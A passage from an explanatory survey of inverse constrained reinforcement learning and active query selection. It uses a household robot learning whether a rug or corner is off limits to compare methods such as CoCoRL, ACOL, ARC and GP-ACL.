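The rug's probability of 0.99 came from comparing a rule with indifference. Suppose the person may also dislike the rug, strongly enough that they would cross on only 5% of deliveries. With illustrative priors, the ten deliveries give:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of ten avoidances | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 0.1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Disliked | 0.2 | 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 | 0.54 |
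| Indifferent | 0.7 | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001 | 0.003 |

The record all but excludes indifference, but it barely separates a rule from a dislike.

More deliveries would help if the learner knew how strong the dislike was. If a person who dislikes rugs had exactly a 5% chance of crossing one on each delivery, 71 deliveries without a crossing would bring the probability of a rule to 0.95. But some people who dislike rugs would never step on one while an equally short route was open. If half of them have such an absolute dislike, it and a rule each have a prior of 0.1 and predict the record equally well. The probability of a rule then can't rise above 0.5, however many deliveries the person makes.

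A different task could separate them. In the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, crossing on 5% of deliveries when the routes are equal means that the person dislikes the rug about as much as three extra steps. If the other route were eight steps longer, they would cross about 99% of the time. One delivery by the long way round would therefore raise the probability of a rule from 0.45 to 0.99. (Someone whose dislike was worth 20 steps would still go round, so this only excludes dislikes up to a certain strength.)

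### Why a penalty can imitate a constraint

*Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee et al., 2022) avoids this problem, as most ICRL work does, by assuming the reward is known. It proves that, under idealized conditions, its method converges to a policy that behaves like the expert's. The proof works because every other policy eventually becomes infeasible, so it guarantees the right behaviour on the demonstrated task but doesn't guarantee that the method learns the right constraint.

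The usual way to plan under a constraint is to subtract λ times the cost from the reward and adjust λ until the plan stays within the budget. With the right λ, a planner that has only this penalty and no constraint can choose the same behaviour as one that obeys the constraint, which is why a penalty and a constraint are so hard to tell apart.

However, the right penalty depends on the task. Suppose the owner of the house allows the person to cross the rug on one delivery in ten. The rug route is worth 2 more than the other route on ordinary days and 5 more on urgent days, and the person uses the full allowance on both. Someone who faces a penalty instead of a limit will be willing to mix the two routes only if the penalty exactly cancels the gain. The penalty would have to be 2 on ordinary days and 5 on urgent days, so no single penalty can explain the behavior on both.

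*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves the general result that, even if the learner knows the reward for each task, there may be no shared penalty that makes the demonstrators' behaviour optimal on all of them. It also proves that inverse reinforcement learning can be unsafe on a single task. In the example, a penalty of exactly 2 makes the routes equally good on ordinary days, so a robot that maximizes the penalized reward could cross the rug every time.

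A hard ban is easier to imitate. Any penalty above 5 keeps the person off the rug on both kinds of day.

### Is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning enough?

*Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that inferring constraints often doesn't require a separate method. Earlier ICRL methods nest searches for a cost function c, a multiplier λ and a policy. But c and λ appear in the objective only as the product λc. If the learner can choose any non-negative multiple of a cost function, it can learn this product directly and skip the search for λ. The problem is then ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with a learned penalty subtracted from a known, fixed reward.

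They tested this on the five simulated robots from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, with five runs per robot. They compared it with the single-score method of Anwar and colleagues on the share of runs with a violation and the reward earned before any violation. The plain version of their method had fewer violations, a statistically significant difference on three of four summary statistics. A version with extra steps to stabilize training also earned significantly more reward on all four.

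The results varied a lot between runs, and on two of the five robots the two approaches were too close to separate. Hugessen and colleagues also trained the policies with a different algorithm, and the older method did badly when they tried that algorithm with it. They therefore don't claim that inverse reinforcement learning is always better. The tests still make it hard to argue that the third search is needed to reproduce safe behaviour on the task the expert demonstrated.

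Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens on other tasks. They call the simpler approach inverse reward correction, because it learns a number to add to the known reward in each state. They agree that it needs fewer samples. Setting other constants aside, their upper bound on the number of samples needed is 1/(1 − γ)² times as large for a constraint as for a correction, which is 100 times as large when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Upper bounds show how many samples are enough, so the real gap could be smaller, but corrections did converge faster in their experiments.

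The old correction can fail when the task changes, because a bigger reward can outweigh it. Yue and colleagues tested this in four small grids, where the goal was worth 1 during learning and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new settings, and the chance of a random move rose from 5% to 10%. In the new settings, policies trained with the old corrections entered forbidden cells, while policies trained with the inferred constraints stopped entering them and earned about as much as the expert. A goal worth 15 is close to the worst case for a penalty fitted to a goal worth 1, so the tests show that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it would.

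For hard constraints, an inferred cost function provably keeps a robot out of certain state-action pairs in the new setting. The guarantee covers only pairs that break the rules in both settings and would have earned more than the expert's behaviour in both, so it doesn't extend to a place that the expert had no reason to enter. There is no such guarantee for soft constraints, because new circumstances can offset a cost much as they offset a penalty. A cost function still works better than a penalty when the reward changes.

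The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the learned function may be nearly the same in both. They differ in how the designer uses it in a new task. Hugessen and colleagues point out that the designer can keep the function as a constraint and let the planner find a new λ. If the goal becomes 15 times as valuable, λ can rise to match. Yue and colleagues carry their corrections into the new task unchanged.

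That choice again depends on whether the person merely dislikes the rug or the rug is forbidden. If the person dislikes crossing it as much as taking three extra steps, a robot acting on their preferences should carry over the penalty of 3 unchanged and cross when the detour is long enough. If the rug is forbidden, the penalty should grow until the robot never crosses. The learned function doesn't determine which is right. Rescaling also magnifies mistakes. With a budget of zero, a learner that assigns a penalty of 3 to the rug and 0.1 to a harmless patch of floor will end up avoiding both.

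### Learning from several tasks

Demonstrations of different tasks can remove some of this doubt, because a rule about the house should hold for every task. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) give the learner the reward for each task and look for one constraint that fits them all. The constraint must permit everything the experts did. Among constraints that meet this requirement, they look for ones that penalize the learner's own high-reward plans, and they train a new policy for each task whenever the constraint changes.

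They tested it in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot could walk through the walls but incurred a penalty for doing so. The experts knew about the walls, but the learner didn't. Each of the ten tasks was to get from the left side of the maze to a cell on the right. A constraint learned from a single task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. With all ten tasks, the learner approximately recovered the walls, and its policies matched the experts on reward and constraint violations.

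Kim and colleagues had to combine the data from all ten tasks during learning. When they learned a separate constraint for each task and then took the average or maximum, the results were poor, probably because a corridor used in only one task looks forbidden in the other nine. A learner trained on all the tasks together needs only one visit to infer that the corridor is open.

One sufficient condition for identifying the constraint completely from demonstrations of different tasks requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 100 on a 25-cell floor with four possible moves. Each expert must be optimal, none may behave like a mixture of the others, and the constraint must prevent each one from earning a higher reward. Even then, the learner recovers the cost function only up to its scale.

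Kim and colleagues consider this too demanding and offer a weaker guarantee. If the observed tasks are a random sample of the tasks the robot will face, enough of them will yield a constraint that is nearly as safe as the experts on average. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee covers only the average, it allows rare failures. If one errand in a thousand passes through the guest room, a robot could satisfy the guarantee and still break a rule there every time.

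The method attributes whatever the known rewards don't explain to the constraint shared across tasks. If a person dislikes crossing the rug in every task, the method will wrongly infer that crossing it is forbidden, unless one of the tasks makes crossing worthwhile despite the dislike.

### When the rewards are unknown too

Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), does not require the rewards to be known. It relies on the fact that a mixture of safe policies is also safe, provided that safety means keeping average costs within a limit. If two people each stay within the limit, someone who copies each of them half the time will too. This holds whatever the two people were trying to achieve, and even if they did it badly.

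Suppose one person takes the rug route on 30% of deliveries and the hallway on the rest. Another takes a route across waxed floor on 20% and the hallway on the rest. CoCoRL can guarantee that the average of the two, 15% rug, 10% wax and 75% hallway, is acceptable. It can't guarantee that taking the hallway every time is acceptable, because both records are consistent with a rule that limits the hallway to 80% of deliveries. Nobody would expect such a rule, but the data can't rule it out without a further assumption.

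Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed safe without further assumptions. They also show that the reward lost through this caution goes to zero as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators are optimal or Boltzmann-rational and their rewards come from the same distribution as those of the robot's future tasks. This result also requires rewards that are linear in the measured features. In grids and a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned constraints that led to safe driving and carried over to new tasks and environments. For example, it can infer how to drive straight on safely from demonstrations of left and right turns. Methods based on inverse reinforcement learning often performed poorly and learned unsafe policies.

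Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to mixtures of what it has seen can't really generalize and may do very badly on a new task. The objection applies to the house. If no demonstrator entered the far corner, no mixture of the demonstrations enters it either, so the robot must stay out, even if its next job is to fetch something from there. Their alternative is less restrictive because it also assumes known rewards and a limited class of constraints.

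### The prior decides the silent cases

Every method needs a default for places the demonstrations don't cover, even if it has no explicit prior. CoCoRL treats them as forbidden. Under Yue and colleagues' conditions for an acceptable cost function, an action the expert never took may have a higher expected cost than the expert's behaviour only if it would also have earned more reward. The same demonstrations therefore leave the far corner forbidden under CoCoRL but allowed under Yue and colleagues' conditions. A Bayesian method also has a default, but its prior expresses that default as a number, which people can dispute.

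Designers often assume few constraints, for example by giving each cell the same small, independent probability of being forbidden. The probability that a path is permitted then depends on the size of the cells. If a path crosses ten cells that the record contains no evidence about, and each has a prior of 0.1, the whole path is permitted with probability 0.35. If the designer makes the cells half as wide, the path crosses 20 of them and the probability falls to 0.12, although nothing in the house has changed. A prior of 0.01 makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. The designer has to choose the prior and the cell size together, or put the prior on whole objects and regions.

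People's rules also tend to cover kinds of things, so a prior can make a ban on one place evidence about similar places. Suppose there is a second rug, in the guest room, where no delivery goes. The table compares two priors, each of which allows for a general rule against rugs and, if there is none, a separate rule for each rug.

| Prior for a general rule | Prior for each separate rule | First rug after ten deliveries | Guest-room rug after ten deliveries |
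|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

Both priors give each rug a probability of about 0.10 of being off limits. After the deliveries, they agree about the first rug but disagree about the guest-room rug. More deliveries past the first rug will hardly change that disagreement, because a rule against walking on any rug and a rule about the first rug alone predict the same behaviour there. A single recording of someone walking across the guest-room rug would exclude the general rule.

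The designer must also decide which features make two objects similar. If the first rug is red, soft and an heirloom, the ban might apply to red things, soft things or heirlooms. Restricting the features in advance can work well when the designer picks the right ones. Kim and colleagues tested one robot with a speed limit and another with a boundary line. They limited the learner to a linear function of the robot's speed or position, and it recovered the true constraint from a single task. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the constraints exactly, although its policies were as safe as the expert's and earned more reward.

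A language model could supply priors from general knowledge. It might give a locked bedroom a much higher probability of being private than a locked broom cupboard, whereas the designer gave both 0.10. These priors would probably be better on average, but the deliveries can't correct them if they are wrong about this household. Checking them would require testing the model on homes with known rules, and a good score on rules that most homes share would reveal little about its accuracy on unusual ones.

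### Is everything else allowed?

People also have to decide what to assume about actions that no rule mentions, and the sensible assumption depends on how they learned the rules. Suppose 10% of the things in a house are off limits, and the owner lists them but remembers only 80%. Something missing from the list is off limits with probability of about 0.02. If the owner instead lists what is allowed, and again remembers 80%, something missing from the list is off limits with probability of about 0.36.

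Shaun Nichols and Jerry Gaus found a similar pattern in experiments that they reported in *Unspoken Rules* (2018). People who learned prohibitions tended to assume that anything else was permitted, while people who learned permissions tended to assume that anything else was prohibited.

Recorded deliveries fit neither case well. Each one shows something permitted, as a list of permissions does, but the owner was carrying things to the study, not trying to cover everything the robot may do. If the owner had known that the robot was learning from the recordings and had tried to show it every place it could go, the untouched far corner would be much stronger evidence that the robot may not go there. The robot would need to know which the owner was doing, and the paths may look the same either way.

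## Which question should the learner put to a person?

The owner could resolve that last doubt by saying whether the deliveries were meant to show everything the robot is allowed to do. A *query* is any request to a person for information, including a request for a demonstration. How the learner frames a query affects what it can learn from the answer, and some honest answers give it no new information.

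### A ban or a dislike?

After the ten deliveries, a learner that allows for dislikes as well as rules assigned a probability of 0.45 to the rug being forbidden and 0.54 to the person merely disliking it. The table shows how answers to different questions would change the 0.45. Its values are calculated assuming that one answer in ten is reversed, and that half of the people who merely dislike the rug would want to say no if a robot asked to cross it. The last column gives the average reduction in uncertainty about whether there is a rule, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

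| Question | After an answer against crossing | After an answer for crossing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would you do here? | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| Is this path over the rug good or bad? | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| Which is better, the rug or an equally long way round? | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.003 |
| May I cross the rug? | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Which is better, the rug or a way round that is eight steps longer? | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
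| Would you cross the rug if the other way took an hour? | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Is there a rule against walking on the rug? | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.53 |

Asking "What would you do here?" yields one more step of a demonstration, so it has the same weakness as the ten deliveries. People who obey a rule against crossing the rug and people who dislike crossing it both go around. Asking for a critique of a path, or for a comparison with an equally long one, doesn't help either, because someone with a mild dislike has as much reason to object to crossing the rug as someone who obeys a rule.

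"May I cross the rug?" works better and is easy to answer, but "no" could mean "I'd rather you didn't". The best options are to ask whether the learner should stay off the rug even if that requires a long detour, or whether crossing the rug is worse than taking one. The answers distinguish a rule from a mild dislike, as a delivery with a long way around the rug does.

Asking whether the person would cross the rug to save an hour may not distinguish a dislike from a rule. A person with an absolute dislike would also refuse, and someone might break a minor house rule to save an hour. Asking whether a guest may cross the rug could separate an absolute dislike from a rule, since a dislike usually applies only to the person who has it.

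If the robot proposes a path through the far corner, away from the rug, the owner may mark that stretch as bad only because it wastes time, so the instructions for a critique should specify whether "bad" means forbidden or just inefficient. If the robot instead asks for a comparison of two paths, the owner has to choose one even if both break a rule.

A question about a feature or a general rule can cover places that the robot has never seen. With a prior of 0.05 for a general rule against rugs and 0.05 for a separate rule about each rug, the probability that the guest-room rug is off limits was 0.53 after the ten deliveries. If the owner answers "Are all rugs off limits?" with the same reliability as above, that probability rises to 0.91 after a yes or falls to 0.15 after a no. The answer also applies to any other rug in the house.

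A designer can also decide in advance what counts as a rule. In *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025), a robot starts with safety constraints that apply to every user, such as not dropping things. It can ask a person to take over a task, teach it a skill or state a preference, such as which shelf a plate goes on, but it has no query for learning new constraints. This spares people some questions, but it gives the robot no obvious way to learn a constraint that only one household has. The robot would presumably have to learn the ban on crossing the rug as a preference, and might then cross it when the detour was long enough.

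### Scoring the possible questions

Suppose the learner can ask whether any one region i is forbidden, and currently gives this a probability pᵢ. Four common rules for choosing the question are:

- **Highest variance.** Choose the region with the largest pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
- **Highest entropy.** Choose the region with the largest H(pᵢ) = −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ), which measures uncertainty in bits.
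- **Largest expected information gain.** Choose the question q with the largest H(C) − Σ P(a given q) H(C given a). C stands for the unknown constraints, and the sum runs over the possible answers a. This is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after an answer.
- **Best expected halving.** For each possible answer, add up the probability of the hypotheses that predict it. Choose the question for which the largest of these totals is smallest. The ideal yes/no question splits the probability in half, and ten such questions, answered reliably, would pick out one hypothesis from 1,024.

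BICRL's samples are enough to apply all four rules for choosing a question, and Papadimitriou and colleagues count active learning among the method's main advantages. If 300 of 1,000 sampled rule sets forbid a state, the variance for that state is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. To score a more complicated question, the learner can work out how a person would answer it under each sampled rule set.

When each question asks directly about a single region and all answers are equally reliable, the four rules always give the same ranking, because each ranks questions by how close the probability is to 0.5. The next table uses the simpler learner again, which considers only a rule or indifference. The owner's answers are right 90% of the time, so each one multiplies or divides the odds of a rule by 9.

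| Place | Probability of a rule | Entropy | Expected information gain | After "forbidden" | After "permitted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.92 |
| Far corner | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Locked room | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

For the corner, the learner estimates the probability that the owner will answer "forbidden" as 0.11 × 0.9 + 0.89 × 0.1 = 0.188. The entropy of that answer is 0.70 bits, but 0.47 bits of it come from the owner's mistakes, which leaves an information gain of 0.23 bits.

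The learner would therefore ask about the corner. If the owner said it was permitted, the learner would next ask about the locked room, even though the robot can't get in, so no answer would change what it does. That question has a calculated gain of 0.21 bits because the calculation counts uncertainty about every rule, including rules that don't affect the robot's behavior. If the designer had given the locked room a prior of 0.5, asking about it would have the highest gain, 0.53 bits.

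The low score for the rug is also misleading. This learner's hypotheses don't include dislikes, so it is almost certain there is a rule and expects to gain only 0.02 bits of information from asking. The learner that allows for dislikes expects 0.53 bits from a suitable question. Expected information gain only measures uncertainty among the hypotheses a learner considers, so a learner that is confident in a wrong answer will ask about something else.

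The rules rank questions differently when the questions are of different kinds. Suppose the learner asks "What would you do here?" at a fork between two equally good routes that it knows are permitted. The answer has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for two options. But every hypothesis predicts the same even split, so the information gain about the constraints is zero. The uncertainty about the answer is aleatoric. A learner that asks wherever it can least predict the person's action can waste many questions at such forks.

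The learner can also get more information by asking about several places at once. If each cell of an unexplored floor is forbidden with an independent probability of 0.1, a reliable answer about one cell gives 0.47 bits. Asking "Is anything in this strip of seven cells off limits?" gives almost a full bit, because the chance that all seven are permitted is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48. A "no" clears all seven cells. After a "yes", the learner asks about smaller parts of the strip.

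None of these scores accounts for how bad a violation would be. As future work, Papadimitriou and Brown suggest using their preference margins, which reflect the severity of each constraint, to help choose queries. A learner equally unsure about a rug and a hot stove would then ask about the stove.

### From binary search to critiques

These selection rules came into the field through work on learning rewards. In 2009, Lopes and colleagues proposed that a learner should ask an expert for the right action in the states where the learner was least sure what to do. In 2011, Cohn and colleagues instead chose questions by the expected gain from each answer, which takes much more computation.

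Neither method came with a guarantee on how many questions it would need. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) supplied one by adapting *generalized binary search*, a version of the halving rule that works even when no question splits the hypotheses exactly in half. The learner starts with a large sample of candidate rewards, each with a prior probability, and asks the expert to choose an action in a state. Melo and Lopes had to extend the earlier theory because an expert may have more than two actions to choose from.

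Melo and Lopes proved that, under suitable conditions, the method converges exponentially fast in the number of answers, and their experiments supported this. They believed it was the first such result for active inverse reinforcement learning. They also showed how to combine answers about actions with answers about rewards. Answers about rewards can help when a person doesn't know which actions to take. For example, someone who gets lost in a maze can still reward a robot for getting out.

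Questions about single actions are awkward for people, who have to imagine one moment out of context. In 2018, Cui and Niekum, in *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, had the learner propose a whole path and the expert mark where it changes from good to bad or back. Their method, ARC, works as follows:

1. Sample possible rewards from the posterior with MCMC, and plan a path that would be best under each sample.
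2. For every action on a path, work out the probability that the expert will label it good, and how far each label would shift the posterior.
3. Multiply each shift by the probability of that label and add the two results. This is the expected information gain for the action.
4. Add up the gains along the path, with less weight on later actions, because their scores depend on guesses about how the expert will label the earlier ones.
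5. Show the expert the path with the highest total, and update the posterior with the labels.

Step 3 needs the probabilities because a label that would shift the posterior a long way may be very unlikely. Step 1 limits the number of candidates, since four possible moves give 65,536 eight-step paths from a single starting point. It also makes the paths easier to judge, because the robot pursues a consistent aim in each one. If the program built a path by picking the most informative action at every step, the robot might go back and forth.

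Cui and Niekum compared ARC with random paths and with the 2009 method on 8 by 8 grids. For each path of eight steps, the expert marked only two change points on average, and the learner got eight labels. In the 2009 method, the expert chose the best action in each of eight separate states. After four rounds, ARC was well ahead of random paths and behind the 2009 method by about the same margin. After 12 rounds, it had nearly caught up with the 2009 method. If marking a change point takes as much effort as choosing an action, ARC learned more than the 2009 method for the same effort throughout.

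The expert in these tests was a program that knew the true reward, so the assumption about effort remains untested. ARC is also slow, because it runs the sampler twice for every action it considers, and each step of the sampler solves a planning problem. The larger difficulty for learning constraints is that ARC defines a good action as an optimal one, so a detour through the far corner counts as bad whether or not it is permitted.

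A small example in the paper shows that uncertainty and performance can be only loosely connected. The program made four queries on a 5 by 5 grid. After each query, it recorded the entropy of its distribution over rewards and the policy loss, which measures how far its plan falls short of the best one.

| Query | Entropy | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231.6 | 32% |
| 2 | 159.9 | 28% |
| 3 | 151.7 | 24% |
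| 4 | 150.4 | 0% |

The second answer removed by far the most uncertainty but barely improved the plan, while the fourth removed hardly any uncertainty but corrected the plan completely. A single run on a toy problem is only weak evidence, but the locked room example shows why this can happen.

### Asking only what could change the plan

If the robot needs a good plan, it should prefer questions whose answers could change the plan. Lindner (2023) applies this argument to rewards in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reasoning that because the aim is to find a good policy, the learner doesn't need to approximate the true reward well everywhere. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* had partly applied this idea earlier by concentrating queries on states where the learned policy might do badly. Its method outperformed standard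 active methods on grids, simulated driving and table setting.

*Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits* (Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2022) presents Adaptive Constraint Learning (ACOL), a method for learning about constraints. A *bandit* problem offers a fixed set of options, and trying one gives noisy information about it. Here each option is a list of numbers x, such as the features of a route. The learner knows the reward, a weighted sum θᵀx, but not the weights φ in the constraint φᵀx ≤ τ. Each query about an option returns a noisy measurement of φᵀx. The learner has to find the highest-reward option that satisfies the constraint, using as few queries as possible.

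ACOL is not Bayesian. It keeps a confidence interval for each option's constraint value and a list of options that could still turn out to be the best. An option leaves the list when one of these things happens:

- Its whole interval lies above the limit, so it is almost certainly forbidden.
- Its whole interval lies within the limit, so it is almost certainly permitted.
- It earns less than another option that is almost certainly permitted.

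ACOL chooses queries that shrink the widest remaining interval on the list and stops when the list is empty. An answer about one option also narrows the intervals of options with similar features.

Suppose the robot can reach a room in three minutes over a rug, four by the hallway, six over waxed floor or nine through the far corner. Once the owner has approved the hallway, only the rug is worth asking about, because it is the only faster route. The robot may be unsure whether the waxed floor and the corner are allowed, but the answer wouldn't change its route on this errand. A locked room isn't worth asking about either, because no available route goes through it.

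Options close to the limit take the most queries. Suppose that each measurement has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and that the answer depends on a single option. Any method then needs at least about 4 measurements on average to be right with probability 0.95 if the option is 1 unit from the limit, and at least about 420 if it is 0.1 units away.

Lindner and colleagues prove that ACOL finds the best permitted option with at least the probability the user sets, such as 95%. In the worst case, no method could use fewer queries, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires a known reward and a single constraint that is linear in the features. Real rules often aren't linear, which Lindner and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

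One set of artificial problems had two options that mattered and a growing number of others that were permitted but clearly worse. As options were added, methods that spread their queries over all of them needed more queries, while ACOL needed about the same number. In another test, a method limited to queries about options already known to be permitted needed far more queries, because the most useful queries are often about options just beyond the limit. Asking about those options is safe if the person judges a description or a simulation, but not if the robot has to try the route first.

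The last test used a driving simulator and a fixed set of controllers. The reward was for keeping to a target speed, and the constraint included usually staying in lane and not getting too close to other cars. Each query returned a random yes or no, with a probability set by the controller's constraint value. ACOL needed fewer queries than the other methods with guarantees, but still about 100,000. The researchers reduced this to about 1,000 by using narrower confidence intervals, tuned by hand. That version has no guarantee, though it always found the right controller when the intervals were above a certain width. At ten seconds an answer, 1,000 questions would take a person almost three hours.

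*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same aim to a Bayesian learner with an imperfect expert. Its selection rule, PAC-EIG, measures expected information gain towards a policy that is probably close to optimal, rather than towards the full reward. The paper proves a bound on the expected number of demonstrations needed, and argues that an earlier heuristic for requesting whole paths can prevent learning altogether. The conference version, *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active IRL* (2025), adds a second rule, Reward-EIG, for designers who want to know the reward itself. A designer who wants a list of the house rules faces the same choice, because the list might include a rule about the locked room that a robot that only makes deliveries doesn't need.

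Recent work on constraints uses both requested demonstrations, as in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, and labels. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), people give binary safety labels, and the robot learns a warning system that can trigger a backup mode. The paper rules out earlier methods that check a safety label repeatedly during training, because here every label takes a person's time. Its survey of related work also covers people physically outlining the safe area, which gives the robot more information than a binary label. One outline around the rug would show where the boundary is, which could otherwise take many yes/no questions, but it wouldn't show whether the owner meant it as a rule or a preference.

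## How can the learner request a demonstration that settles the matter?

Asking "What would you do here?" revealed almost nothing about the rug, because the person had an equally good way round it. To make the same request more informative, a learner that can choose the start and goal of a demonstration should pick them so that the best route, if there were no rule, would run through the region in doubt. If the person then takes a worse route to avoid that region, a rule would explain why.

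When the expert passes up a route that is only equally good, the choice is harder to interpret. The informal explanation in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* counts such a route as a violation if the expert never takes it, but the paper's formal conditions don't. The learner can avoid the problem by requesting a task in which the doubtful route is strictly better.

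### Making the corner worth visiting

After ten deliveries, the probability of a rule about the far corner was 0.11, because nobody going from the kitchen to the study has a reason to pass through it. The learner could ask the person to carry a box from a shelf on one side of the corner to a cupboard on the other. The route through the corner is three steps shorter than the only other route. With β = 0.46, the value that gave the corner its p0 of 0.01, the person would take the shorter route 80% of the time if the corner were allowed.

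Each time the person avoids the corner, the odds of a rule against it rise by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. The probability goes from 0.11 to 0.38 after one demonstration, 0.76 after two and 0.94 after three. Reaching 0.94 from ordinary deliveries would take nearly 500 trips. If the person walks through the corner even once, there is no hard ban.

The learner expects a crossing on the first request with probability 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.71. That request yields 0.22 bits of information on average over both outcomes. Asking directly whether the corner is forbidden yields 0.23 bits if one answer in ten is wrong. The table shows how the value of a demonstration depends on the task.

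| Route through the corner | p0 | Probability of a rule after one avoidance | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps longer (an ordinary delivery) | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0015 |
| Equally long | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 steps shorter | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 10 steps shorter | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.45 |

The shortcut should contain only one doubtful region. If it crosses two, each with an independent prior probability of 0.11 of being forbidden, then after three avoidances the learner is 97% sure that at least one is forbidden but only 51% sure about each. Chou and colleagues had this problem with the two cells their 2018 program couldn't tell apart. A start or goal between the two regions would let the learner test them separately.

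The person also needs a permitted way to finish the task. If the box were in the corner itself, someone who obeyed a ban could only refuse to fetch it.

### How GP-ACL chooses a start and a goal

A designer can find such errands by eye on a floor plan, but this is much harder when the robot is a drone or a seven-joint arm. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, by Zheng Qiu, Chih-Yuan Chiu and Glen Chou, presents an algorithm for these cases called GP-ACL. It builds on the Gaussian process (GP) method that learns from tight points, the places where a path presses against the boundary of a constraint. The researchers believe GP-ACL is the first method to request demonstrations for learning constraints in continuous spaces.

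Ideally, the program would choose the start and goal whose demonstration touches the boundary where the GP is most uncertain. But it can't predict the demonstration without knowing the constraint, and finding the tight points of every possible path would take too much computation. GP-ACL uses an approximation:

1. Fit a GP to the tight points in the demonstrations so far.
2. Draw several complete constraint functions from the GP. They resemble each other near the tight points and differ elsewhere.
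3. On the boundary of each sampled constraint, find the point where the GP's variance is highest.
4. Place two pairs of starts and goals around that point, using a different rule for each pair.
5. Collect a demonstration for each pair, extract its tight points and go back to step 1.

A path gives the GP new information only where it touches the boundary. The learner doesn't know where the boundary is, so each sample is a different guess at its location. The default settings allow two rounds of requests.

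The first placement rule is for boundaries that bulge outwards, like the edge of the round table with a radius of one metre. Suppose someone has walked past its north edge, nobody has been to the south, and one sampled constraint puts the south edge in the right place. The program picks a point slightly inside that edge, say 10 cm, and draws an east-west line through it. The line leaves the table about 44 cm to either side of that point, and the program places the start and goal just beyond the two exits. A straight path between them would cross the table, so the shortest permitted path bends round the south edge and touches it. This supplies the second tight point that earlier lowered the probability for the open floor to the south from 0.51 to 0.13. In three or more dimensions, many lines fit this description, and the program picks the one with the longest stretch inside the sampled obstacle.

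The second rule is for boundaries that curve inwards, like the hollow of a U-shaped sofa. The line passes through the obstacle, with one end in the hollow and the other behind the sofa, so the person has to go round. The researchers expect such a path to press against the boundary, but this is less certain than with a bulge. On a flat floor, a shortest path is like a stretched string and doesn't touch the bottom of a hollow. It isn't known which way the true boundary curves, so the program uses both rules for every sample.

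Unlike the learner in the corner example, GP-ACL can fail to learn from a demonstration that rules out an obstacle. If the suspected obstacle isn't there, the person walks straight across the floor, which shows that the floor is permitted. But the path has no tight points, so the GP gains no observation from it, and the program could request almost the same demonstration again.

### Targeted and random requests

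The researchers compared GP-ACL with a version of the same learner that used random starts and goals. They tested both on simulated vehicles: a "unicycle" that can turn and drive forwards, a quadcopter drone, and a point mass that a controller accelerates. Accuracy is the share of randomly sampled positions that the learner correctly classified as permitted or forbidden.

| Vehicle and obstacle | GP-ACL | Random starts and goals |
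|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first shape | 0.9996 | 0.9788 |
| Unicycle, second shape | 1.0 | 0.9912 |
| Unicycle, third shape | 0.9956 | 0.9492 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 0.9919 | 0.9423 |
| Point mass in three dimensions, merged ellipsoids | 0.9914 | 0.9724 |
| Point mass in two dimensions, rectangle | 0.9762 | 0.9692 |

Random requests already gave high accuracy, because most sampled positions are far from any boundary and easy to classify, so the difference is clearer in the errors. For the third unicycle shape, GP-ACL misclassified 11 of 2,500 positions, compared with 127 for random requests, and most of the improvement was near the edges of obstacles. The rectangle improved least, with errors falling from 3.1% to 2.4%. Better-placed demonstrations probably can't help much with the rectangle, since a smooth GP function fits sharp corners poorly wherever the tight points are.

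The researchers also tested a seven-joint arm, both in simulation and with a real arm and obstacle. They report that GP-ACL was more accurate there too, but they don't give a number for accuracy because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample well. Their evidence is a set of pictures in which GP-ACL makes fewer errors.

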